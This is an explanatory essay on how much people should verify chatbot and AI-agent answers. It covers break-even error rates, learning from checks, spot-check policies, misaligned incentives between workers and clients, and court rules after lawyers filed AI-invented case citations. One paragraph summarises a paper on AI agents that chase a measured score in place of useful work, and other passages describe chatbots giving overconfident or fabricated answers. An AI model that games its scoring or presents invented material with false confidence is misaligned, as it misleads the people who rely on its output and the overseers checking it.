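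A reader is harder to excuse when she could easily have found the information she lacked. Someone who thinks a chatbot's confidence means it has already checked the answer could correct that belief by reading OpenAI's help page. It is also a mistake to treat a longer explanation as better evidence, at least when the extra text doesn't help her tell whether the answer is right. Skipping a worthwhile check for either reason is a bad decision.

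## Learning from experience how much to check

With an hour at stake, the reader in the running example can skip the two-minute check if fewer than about 4.5% of the answers are wrong. To know whether the error rate is that low, she needs a record of right and wrong answers, which she gets mainly by checking. So she has to check many answers before she can tell that she can skip the check.

Computer scientists study this problem as *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes someone in a packing plant who is learning to recognise bad apples by their appearance. Tasting an apple shows whether it is bad, but nobody will buy it afterwards, and she learns nothing about the apples she lets through. A card company has the same difficulty with fraud, because it can only find out whether a payment was genuine by investigating it.

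Someone using a chatbot isn't quite as badly off, because some missed errors come to light later, as Caldass's did at the airport, though others never do. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated users get accurate evidence about the AI when they verify an answer. When they don't, the evidence is weaker and makes the AI look better than it is. A user who stops checking can therefore overrate the AI for a long time.

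### What a check is worth for later answers

The break-even rule counts only the benefit of checking the current answer. By checking, the user also learns something about later answers of the same kind, so a check can be worth doing even when the rule alone wouldn't justify it.

Suppose she starts using a chatbot for a new kind of question. She thinks there is an 80% chance that 2% of its answers are wrong and a 20% chance that 12% are. She therefore puts the chance that the next answer is wrong at 4%, just under break-even, so under the rule she skips the check. Skipping it leaves her estimate unchanged, so she skips the next check too and never finds out which error rate is right.

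Suppose she checks the first 30 answers anyway, and continues only if she finds at least two errors. On average, those 30 checks take about seven minutes more than they save. If the chatbot is the bad one, she has roughly an 80% chance of finding at least two errors, and each later check then saves her more than three minutes. If it is the good one, she has about an 8% chance of finding that many through bad luck and continuing to check needlessly. Averaged over these possibilities, the trial saves her 27 seconds on every later answer. She has made up the lost time after about 16 more answers, and after 100 she is about 38 minutes ahead.

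The gain from learning a chatbot's error rate depends on how often the question comes up. A traveller who asks about entry rules only once in her life will have no later questions about them, so the rule for a single answer is the right one for her.

A reader can learn how much to check without losing much in the long run. Grant and Leslie analyse a method called *Thompson sampling*. A reader using it with a chatbot would pick an error rate at random from those she still finds plausible, favouring the likelier ones, and check the answer if that rate is above break-even. At first she checks often because many rates are plausible. If the chatbot turns out to be good, she rarely checks. Her total extra loss, compared with someone who knew the error rates from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Over four times as many answers, her extra loss is about twice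 as large in total, and so about half as large per answer.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that checking has another benefit, because people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves. If so, a reader who never checks also misses practice that would have helped her catch more errors. The theory draws on earlier research about automation and memory, but researchers have yet to test its own predictions.

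### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn how well an AI's confidence predicts whether it is right. They gave 200 people 50 trials each. In every trial, coloured dots moved on the screen for one second, an AI said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly and earned one cent if they had. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only way to do well was to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

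The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

| AI's confidence | Best rule for believing the AI | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

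By the end, people who saw the overconfident AI did as well as those who saw the standard one. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, while they accepted 92% of the right ones, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

The reversed AI was harder to learn because it was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. Of the people who saw it, 44% failed to learn the pattern, judging at most 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups. People can correct for a consistent bias by changing how confident the AI must be before they accept its answer, but these participants had to stop treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right.

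Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two moving parts. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that the participant gives it of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's baseline trust in the AI and w is her sensitivity to its confidence. A participant with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to how much the result surprised her.

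Participants began with a b of about 0.6 and a w of about 0.7, so they treated "60% sure" as a 71% chance of being right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had a b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8, and they treated "60% sure" as roughly a 32% chance. The lower b means they trusted the AI less overall, and the higher w means they paid more attention to differences in its confidence. The people who failed with the reversed AI ended with a w near zero, so they had stopped using its confidence but hadn't learned to treat higher confidence as a sign that it was more likely to be wrong.

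### What everyday use lacks

Participants had nearly ideal conditions for learning because the AI was wrong in about 25 of 50 trials and they found out each time. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a reader has to check about 500 answers to find that many errors.

The AI's confidence was also far more informative than that of most chatbots. Someone who understood it perfectly could have correctly judged 97% of the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers to Sánchez's document questions, which leaves a user little variation to learn from.

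Even a well-calibrated AI can cause this difficulty, because if it is very accurate, most of its probabilities must be close to certainty. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells were cancerous, and practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw its well-calibrated probabilities, which were often close to certainty. Others saw more cautious probabilities from the same AI, and others saw only its verdicts. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. The experiment measured people's confidence in their own judgments, not their trust in the AI, so it is only indirect evidence about learning when to check.

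Lack of feedback is the biggest obstacle to learning how much to check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. People trusted the AI from the start and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, so a user who never sees such evidence may keep her initial trust.

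Late feedback is better than none, but people learn less from it. In an experiment from *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learning to sort items into categories reached 82% accuracy with immediate feedback and 74% when it came later. The real gap was probably wider, because these figures leave out 20 people who never learned the task, 17 of whom had deferred feedback. A missed error from a chatbot may take weeks to surface, and by then the reader may have forgotten how confident the answer sounded.

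Without feedback, people fall back on whether the AI agrees with them. If a reader is right on a share a of yes-or-no questions, a chatbot is right on a share q, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a share

a · q + (1 − a) · (1 − q)

If she is right 90% of the time, she will agree with an 80% accurate chatbot on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, so how often she agrees with a chatbot is some evidence of its accuracy. If she is only guessing, she will agree with either of them half the time.

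It therefore makes sense for her to give more weight to agreement on questions she feels sure about. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* models this strategy. In three experiments, Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* found that people's reliance depends on this kind of agreement. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. A lawyer who finds that a chatbot agrees with her about contracts has learned little about how reliable its answers are on tax in another country.

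### How many clean checks are enough

If a share p of answers are wrong, the chance that n perfect checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For instance, after 100 checks that find no errors, a reader can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the answers are wrong.

Lijo uses the rule to calculate how many answers a user should check before they stop checking. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600. The break-even error rate is 0.85%, and showing that a model is below it takes 352 checks in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task.

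The check in the running example catches only 80% of errors, so a clean result is weaker evidence and she needs about 3 / (s · p*) clean checks.

| Loss from a missed error | Break-even error rate | Clean checks needed | Time they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 6 | 12 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 4.5% | 81 | 2.7 hours |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.25% | 1,489 | About 50 hours |

This is a strict test. If 3% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, the reader with an hour at stake would do better to skip the checks, but she has only a 14% chance of finding no errors in 81 checks. If she finds one error, she needs 129 checks in total to reach the same level of confidence.

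The break-even rule uses only her best estimate of the error rate, so she doesn't have to be 95% sure. If she starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 26 clean checks are enough to bring her estimate below 4.5%. She would be less certain than after 81, but the extra 55 checks would take her almost two hours, which is worthwhile only if she expects to ask many more questions of the same kind.

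Lijo's own experiment produced a long enough record. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1% at 95% confidence. That is under the experiment's break-even rate of 4.5%, so a company could have skipped the review. He calls the count generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings and so weren't fully independent.

### Auditing the confidence itself

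Learning whether a chatbot's confidence scores are accurate is harder than learning how often it is wrong. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that if a share ε of a model's answers are wrong, nobody can detect a miscalibration of about that size with fewer than roughly 1/ε answers checked against the truth. If 1% are wrong, for example, a hundred checked answers will contain one error on average, which is too few to tell whether "99% sure" should have been "98% sure".

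With more answers than that, the measurement still improves slowly. The smallest calibration error that anyone can reliably measure is about

(L · ε / m)^(1/3)

where L here is a limit on how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change from one confidence level to the next. For the error rate alone, the corresponding figure is about √(ε/m). If a reader has checked 200 answers, 5% were wrong and L is 1, she knows the error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. But she could miss a calibration error of six points, which is larger than the error rate itself. To halve these figures, she would need four times as many checks for the error rate and eight times as many for calibration.

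This problem gets worse in relative terms as models improve. If the error rate falls from 16% to 2%, errors become eight times rarer, but the smallest measurable calibration error only halves. Wang also proves that nobody can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without knowing some right answers, however many times they question the model or ask another model to judge it. A well-calibrated chatbot and a badly calibrated one could produce exactly the same answers and scores, so the only way to tell them apart would be to compare their answers with the truth.

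These are worst-case limits on measuring calibration at every level of confidence, but a reader only needs to know the error rate among the answers she plans to leave unchecked. If those are the ones marked "98% sure", she can use all her test checks on them. Wang finds that an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to test can measure calibration about as efficiently as they can measure accuracy.

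### A policy of spot checks

A reader who has stopped checking every answer still needs to check a sample, as a factory does when it stops inspecting every part. She should draw the sample at random from the answers she would normally accept. If she checks only answers that look odd, she learns how often odd-looking answers are wrong, but little about how often fluent ones are.

Engineers use the same method to train AI systems. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), a program predicts when an easily available source of guidance will disagree with an expert. It would otherwise learn whether its prediction was right only when it predicted a disagreement, so it also checks a random sample of the cases where it expects agreement. It counts errors separately for each type of action, since common types would otherwise hide mistakes on rare ones.

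Chatbot users need separate counts for a similar reason. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a user who learns where an AI is reliable by checking its answers. She learns from each check about similar tasks, but nothing about very different ones. She can learn quickly if her work is narrow and repetitive, but slowly if she asks about everything. So a user might sort her questions into a few types, such as travel rules, medical facts and spreadsheet formulas, and check a random sample of answers from each.

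How many answers a reader should spot-check depends on how much she would lose if the error rate rose. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and each error she misses would lose her an hour. Checking one answer in ten takes about 11 minutes more per 100 answers than it saves by catching errors. If the error rate then jumped to 15%, her spot checks would take about 83 answers on average to find an error, and by then she would have lost about 345 minutes compared with checking everything. If she checked one answer in four, she would lose 28 minutes per 100 answers while the error rate stayed at 2%, but only about 115 minutes after a jump. If such jumps happen once in 1,000 answers, she should check a little under one in five. She can check fewer if missed errors quickly become obvious.

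Finding an error should lead to more checks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, suggest starting with a cautious estimate of an AI's success rate and updating it after each success or failure. For example, a reader could start as if she had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one. After 30 clean checks, her estimated error rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and she can move to spot checks. If a spot check then finds an error, the estimate rises to 2 in 41, or 4.9%. That is above break-even, so she goes back to checking every answer of that type until the estimate falls again. (This simple count treats the checks as perfect.)

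When the developer replaces the model or her task changes, she should start a new record. At two checks a week, reaching 81 checks would take her about 40 weeks, and she might well be using a different model by then. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials checked by an expert, warns that students can go on trusting a "verified" label after an update has changed what the model writes. It recommends recording who checked what, and when.

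An old record can also make her too cautious. Gans shows that a user who avoids the tasks an AI used to fail at may never discover that a new version can do them. She would find out by occasionally trying the AI on those tasks. Zhou and colleagues leave open how much weight old evidence should keep after the model changes, and the answer probably depends on how similar the new model is to the old one.

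Their main model covers AI agents that carry out long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil every later step. They use it to calculate when the user should confirm the work so far to minimise the total time. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the others. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best plan is to check after the second and third steps and then not again until the end.

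In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. People were poor judges of when to check. They expected the shopping tasks to need few checks because shopping seemed easy, but the agents often failed at them.

Zhou and colleagues also comment that as an agent's errors become rare, checks serve less to catch errors and more to keep the user's trust accurate. They don't derive this from their model, which includes only time and has error rates as inputs. The spot checks in the example above fit this description. At a 2% error rate, each one takes the reader, on average, about a minute more than it saves on the answer she checks, so only what she learns about other answers can justify it.

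Few people will make 81 checks on one type of question, but a team of 20 that kept a shared record would need only about four each. Colleagues can also discourage each other from checking. In the simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, users who told each other about their experiences with the AI came to agree but didn't overrely more. When they could instead see how many of their peers accepted answers unchecked, and this made skipping checks more attractive, the measure of overreliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. Making checks visible as well reversed the effect.

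## When someone else pays for the missed error

Suppose the reader in the running example uses a chatbot to answer a client's questions, and she knows that 5% of its answers are wrong. If an error gets through, she spends ten minutes apologising and sending a correction, while the client loses 1,000 minutes of work. The two-minute check is worth doing at error rates above 50% if she counts only her own ten minutes, but above 0.25% if she counts the client's 1,000. On average, skipping the check saves her about 1.8 minutes per answer, while the client loses about 40.

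She is right about the chatbot, and its confidence may be perfectly calibrated. But at any error rate between 0.25% and 50%, the client would want the answer checked and she would not, even if they agree on every fact. While she can decide how much her own time is worth, she has no right to disregard the client's loss.

### How much of the loss she has to bear

She would check if she had to bear enough of the client's loss on top of her own ten minutes.

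| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of the client's loss she must bear before checking pays for her |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 24.5% |
| 0.3% | 83% |

The more accurate the chatbot, the harder it is to get her to check its answers. A bonus for correct work doesn't solve this, because if 1% of answers are wrong, someone who never checks still earns it 99 times out of 100. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits Bastani and Cachon (2025) with showing that, under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people checking grows rapidly as AI gets more accurate. Her employer can avoid this by planting errors. If 5% of the answers contain a planted error, a penalty of about 55 minutes for each one she misses is enough to make checking worthwhile, however rare real errors are.

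Companies can face the same conflict with the rest of society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a company that pays the full cost of checking its AI's work but bears only a fraction of the harm from errors. In this model, checking falls to zero as that fraction does. Companies also have less reason to check than society does because checking produces tools and legal precedents that help other companies.

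*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) concludes that owners don't always do too little checking of AI agents that chase a measured score instead of doing useful work. Checks discourage this behavior, but if all firms check more, useful production expands, wages rise and each owner earns less than expected. A small coordinated cut in checking would then make society better off, unless the firms share a common risk. In that case, moving some spending from AI capacity to checking would help.

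### Choosing whether to use the AI and how hard to check it

A worker can also avoid AI errors by doing the task herself. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses what share of her tasks to give to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying the results. She finds more errors with more effort, though with diminishing returns, and redoes any task in which she finds one. Her employer gains more than she does from a success, loses more from a failure, and counts only part of her effort against its payoff.

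Let w be the probability that she gets a task right by herself, a the probability that the AI does, and C the effort the task would take her. Let B be the difference between her payoff from a success and her payoff from a failure. If she gives the task to the AI and doesn't check, her payoff changes by

C − B · (w − a)

She saves the effort but gives up some accuracy. Verifying the AI's answer with catch rate s then adds

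(1 − a) · s · (B · w − C)

minus the effort of verifying. This works like the break-even rule, except that correcting an error means redoing the whole task, which succeeds only with probability w.

In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. B is 14 for the worker and 26 for the employer, who counts 30% of her effort. The worker therefore often gains from unchecked delegation, because it benefits her whenever the task would take her more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer would gain only if the task took her more than about 8.7 units, and no task in the example takes more than five, so unchecked delegation always leaves the employer worse off.

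The paper's formulas give these results for three workers who differ in speed and in skill at checking.

| Worker | Best option for her | Tasks done correctly | Change in the employer's payoff from having AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (C = 2), poor at checking | Delegate, don't check | 65% | −2.0 |
| Slow (C = 2), good at checking | Delegate and check | 80% | +1.7 |
| Fast (C = 1), poor at checking | Work alone | 75% | 0 |

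Small differences between workers can lead to large differences in how much they delegate. The worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate either all of them or none. If the fast worker gradually gets better at checking, she keeps working alone until her skill reaches a threshold, then delegates everything and catches just over a third of the AI's errors. At that point 74% of her tasks are right, slightly fewer than when she worked alone, even though she has become better at checking. If her checking improves further, the employer gains too. Huang and colleagues also added a cost that rises faster as she delegates more. Some workers then delegated only part of their work, which made the switch more gradual but didn't remove the conflict with the employer.

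### Why a better AI can lower quality

Suppose a new version of the AI is right 70% of the time instead of 65%. The fast worker who is poor at checking now gives up only 0.7 by delegating and saves one unit of effort, so she stops working alone and uses the AI's answers unchecked. The share of her tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%, which leaves her employer worse off. If the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, the employer would gain as well.

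In an extension, Huang and colleagues let the worker be mistaken about the AI's accuracy. If the fast worker believes the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is still 65%, she makes the same switch, her accuracy falls to 65%, and she herself ends up worse off. If workers underrate the AI, more of them work alone, which reduces both the employer's gains from good checkers and the harm from poor ones. An overconfident chatbot could lead workers to overrate it. Fixing its calibration would protect the worker from misjudging her own interests, but it wouldn't align them with her employer's.

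In the model, paying workers directly for verification led more of them to verify and reduced the harm to the employer. Offering a larger reward for success had mixed results, partly because the employer has to fund it. More effort always catches more errors in the model, but if a real employer pays for visible effort, workers may open many links and correct few errors.

Huang and colleagues also applied the model to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-rays. A case counted as correct only if the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right without the AI's output and 15 with it, while the AI alone got 14. The researchers inferred from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better working alone.

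That catch rate depends on a single extra correct case. The researchers also left out cases where the clinician seemed to have overridden a correct AI answer, so the calculation doesn't count right answers that checking made wrong. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the researchers subtracted part of that time, assuming it was spent entering data. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

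### How skipping checks spreads

Workers also take cues from one another. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated users relied on AI too much when they could see their peers skipping checks. Each simulation had 400 users who faced 100 tasks each. As peer influence rose from zero to its strongest setting, the share of choices that involved checking fell from 29% to 0.2%. The decline was gradual, so a manager would be less likely to notice it than a sudden collapse.

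The table compares three remedies for users with hard tasks and a poor AI. *Regret* is how far a user's average payoff falls short of the best she could have got.

| Condition | Choices that involved checking | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Users see peers accept answers unchecked | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking also takes a quarter of the effort | 12% | 0.24 |
| Peer influence is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
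| Users also see peers check | 100% | 0.07 |

Making checks visible did best, but the comparison favored it because the simulation gave seeing a peer check more than three times the influence of seeing a peer accept an answer. Everyone then checked everything, so the remaining regret must come from tasks where checking wasn't the best option. The effort of checking mattered more than the table suggests. When the simulation varied many settings under these hard conditions, that effort affected overreliance more than any other setting.

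The simulation includes no clients, and users bear all the losses. It extends Huang and colleagues' model by showing that one person's decision to skip a check can change what her colleagues do. If her colleagues' work also affects clients, her decision puts their clients at risk as well as her own.

### What lawyers have to check

A lawyer who doesn't look up a case saves a few minutes, but her client can lose a lawsuit over it. The American Bar Association addressed this in its 2024 Formal Opinion 512. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the opinion along with New York's rules on legal AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. She may check less if her experience with a tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". For instance, if she has many long contracts to summarise, she may test the tool on a few of them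 instead of reading them all herself.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) contains a stricter alternative, a model rule that judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a court paper must "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, they certify that they have done so, and the court can punish them if they haven't. The order advises against making people disclose AI use, which some New York judges had previously required, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

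National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues against the sliding scale. Developers keep changing their tools, so a lawyer's good experience last week may be a poor guide to today's version, and Formal Opinion 512 calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". The opinion also cites a study in which specialist legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Even at 17%, a lawyer has about a 16% chance of getting ten good answers in a row, so a short run of successes is poor evidence that a tool is reliable. But this argument counts more against relying on casual experience than against adjusting how much to check. The article accepts that, for a first pass, lawyers could rely on a recent test of the same tool on the same kind of documents, and it ends by telling them to verify "according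 to risk".

A written rule to verify AI output may also have little effect. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi fee dispute, lawyers on both sides cited cases that AI had invented. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers in June 2026 and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) notes that one of those two was a partner in a firm whose policy already required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The judge fined the other two $1,000 each and found that they had broken the rules by signing the filings, according to The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026). She also cancelled the trial and put the case on hold, so the clients bore the consequences of the missed errors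 too.

Williams argues that the firm's policy failed because it told lawyers to verify without saying how much verification the tool and task required. But the partner admitted that she hadn't verified the citations at all, so a more precise policy might not have helped. Her case looks more like the running example, where the person who has to check expects to lose little by skipping it. Sanctions raise that expected loss, at least for errors a court is likely to find.

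### What a signature can't show

Williams argues more broadly that lawyers can't sensibly decide how much to check without knowing how often a tool fails at a task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. He finds that New York's rules and guidelines repeatedly call for this evidence but, because it doesn't exist, rely instead on training, checklists and human review. A signature confirming that a review took place doesn't show that the review would have caught an error.

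Review also works much better on some errors than on others. An invented case is easy to look up. If a brief leaves out a case that the court is bound to follow, nothing in the brief shows that it is missing, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Caldass had the same difficulty with the missing ESTA. Real cases that don't support the claim fall between these extremes. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog describes a 2026 appeal in which the court sanctioned two lawyers for such citations and for more than two dozen fake ones. Software doesn't yet solve the problem. In a test by Liu and colleagues that Williams cites, the tool that found the most planted citation errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than wrong ones.

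Courts accept measured error rates in one area, the search for relevant documents in a large collection. Lawyers can use software for the search, then check a sample by hand to estimate how many documents it missed. This works because the collection is fixed, people can judge a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. A brief is harder because a single invented case can be unacceptable even if the average error rate is low.

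A review rule also burdens some people more than others. New York's model rule applies to people without a lawyer, who may need AI the most and be least able to tell whether a real case supports their argument. For them, checking takes a lot of effort and catches a small share of the errors. They can still look up whether each case exists, but if they certify more than that, they may be vouching for something they can't judge.

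### Checking every reference and sampling the data

Researchers can check for some types of error more thoroughly than others. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* has students check every reference a chatbot gives from memory, but only a quarter of the data that a specialist tool extracts from papers it can open. That sample should be stratified, with some items from each category. The course justifies checking every reference by putting the rate of invented bibliographic details at 30% to 50%. That range comes from older studies and may be too high for current chatbots, but if a false reference would waste an hour of a reader's time, the usual two-minute check is worth doing at any error rate above about 4.5%.

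Checking a random quarter of the data leaves most of the errors in place, but it helps show whether the error rate is high enough to justify checking the rest. If a student extracts 200 figures and four are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain one of the errors on average, and there is a 31% chance that it will contain none. For judging the error rate, the number of figures checked matters more than the percentage. A quarter of 2,000 figures is 500, which is plenty, but a quarter of 20 is only five. If one figure determines the review's conclusion, the student should check it whether or not it falls in the sample.

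### When to require a check every time

The case for fixed rules is strongest when other people bear the loss and nobody can easily tell which answers are risky. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 0.1% of routine questions and 5% of difficult ones, and each missed error wastes 1,000 minutes of a client's time. A two-minute check that catches 80% of errors loses an average of about 1.2 minutes on a routine answer and saves about 38 on a difficult one. Checking every answer therefore saves time overall if more than about 3% of the questions are difficult.

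A worker who could pick out the difficult questions would do better still, but she may not be able to, and she has a reason to decide that most questions are routine. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed silent defects in code while feeling highly confident, so her sense of having checked enough isn't a reliable guide either. An employer can at least see whether she followed a fixed rule, but can't easily enforce a rule to use good judgment until something goes wrong.

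The same rule wastes time when little depends on the answer. If a missed error would lose only ten minutes and 5% of answers are wrong, each required check wastes about 1.8 minutes on average, or an hour and a half over 50 answers. People under this pressure may start to sign off after only a glance at the answer.

Such token checks can be worse than none. Suppose the client would normally check each answer herself. At a 5% error rate, she would lose about 12 minutes per answer on average, including checking time. If she instead trusts the signature the rule requires from the worker and stops checking, but the worker's glance catches only 2% of errors, her average loss rises to 49 minutes.

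Fixed rules therefore suit narrow checks that take little time, catch a known type of error and leave evidence. A court can reasonably require a lawyer to open every case she cites and record the passage she relies on, since she should need those passages anyway. A useful rule for finding what a brief leaves out is much harder to write. The amount of checking for omissions has to vary with the task, but the person who saves time by skipping the check shouldn't decide the amount alone. A firm could set it using a shared record of errors found in random samples, counting the client's losses along with its own, and return to full checks when the tool changes.
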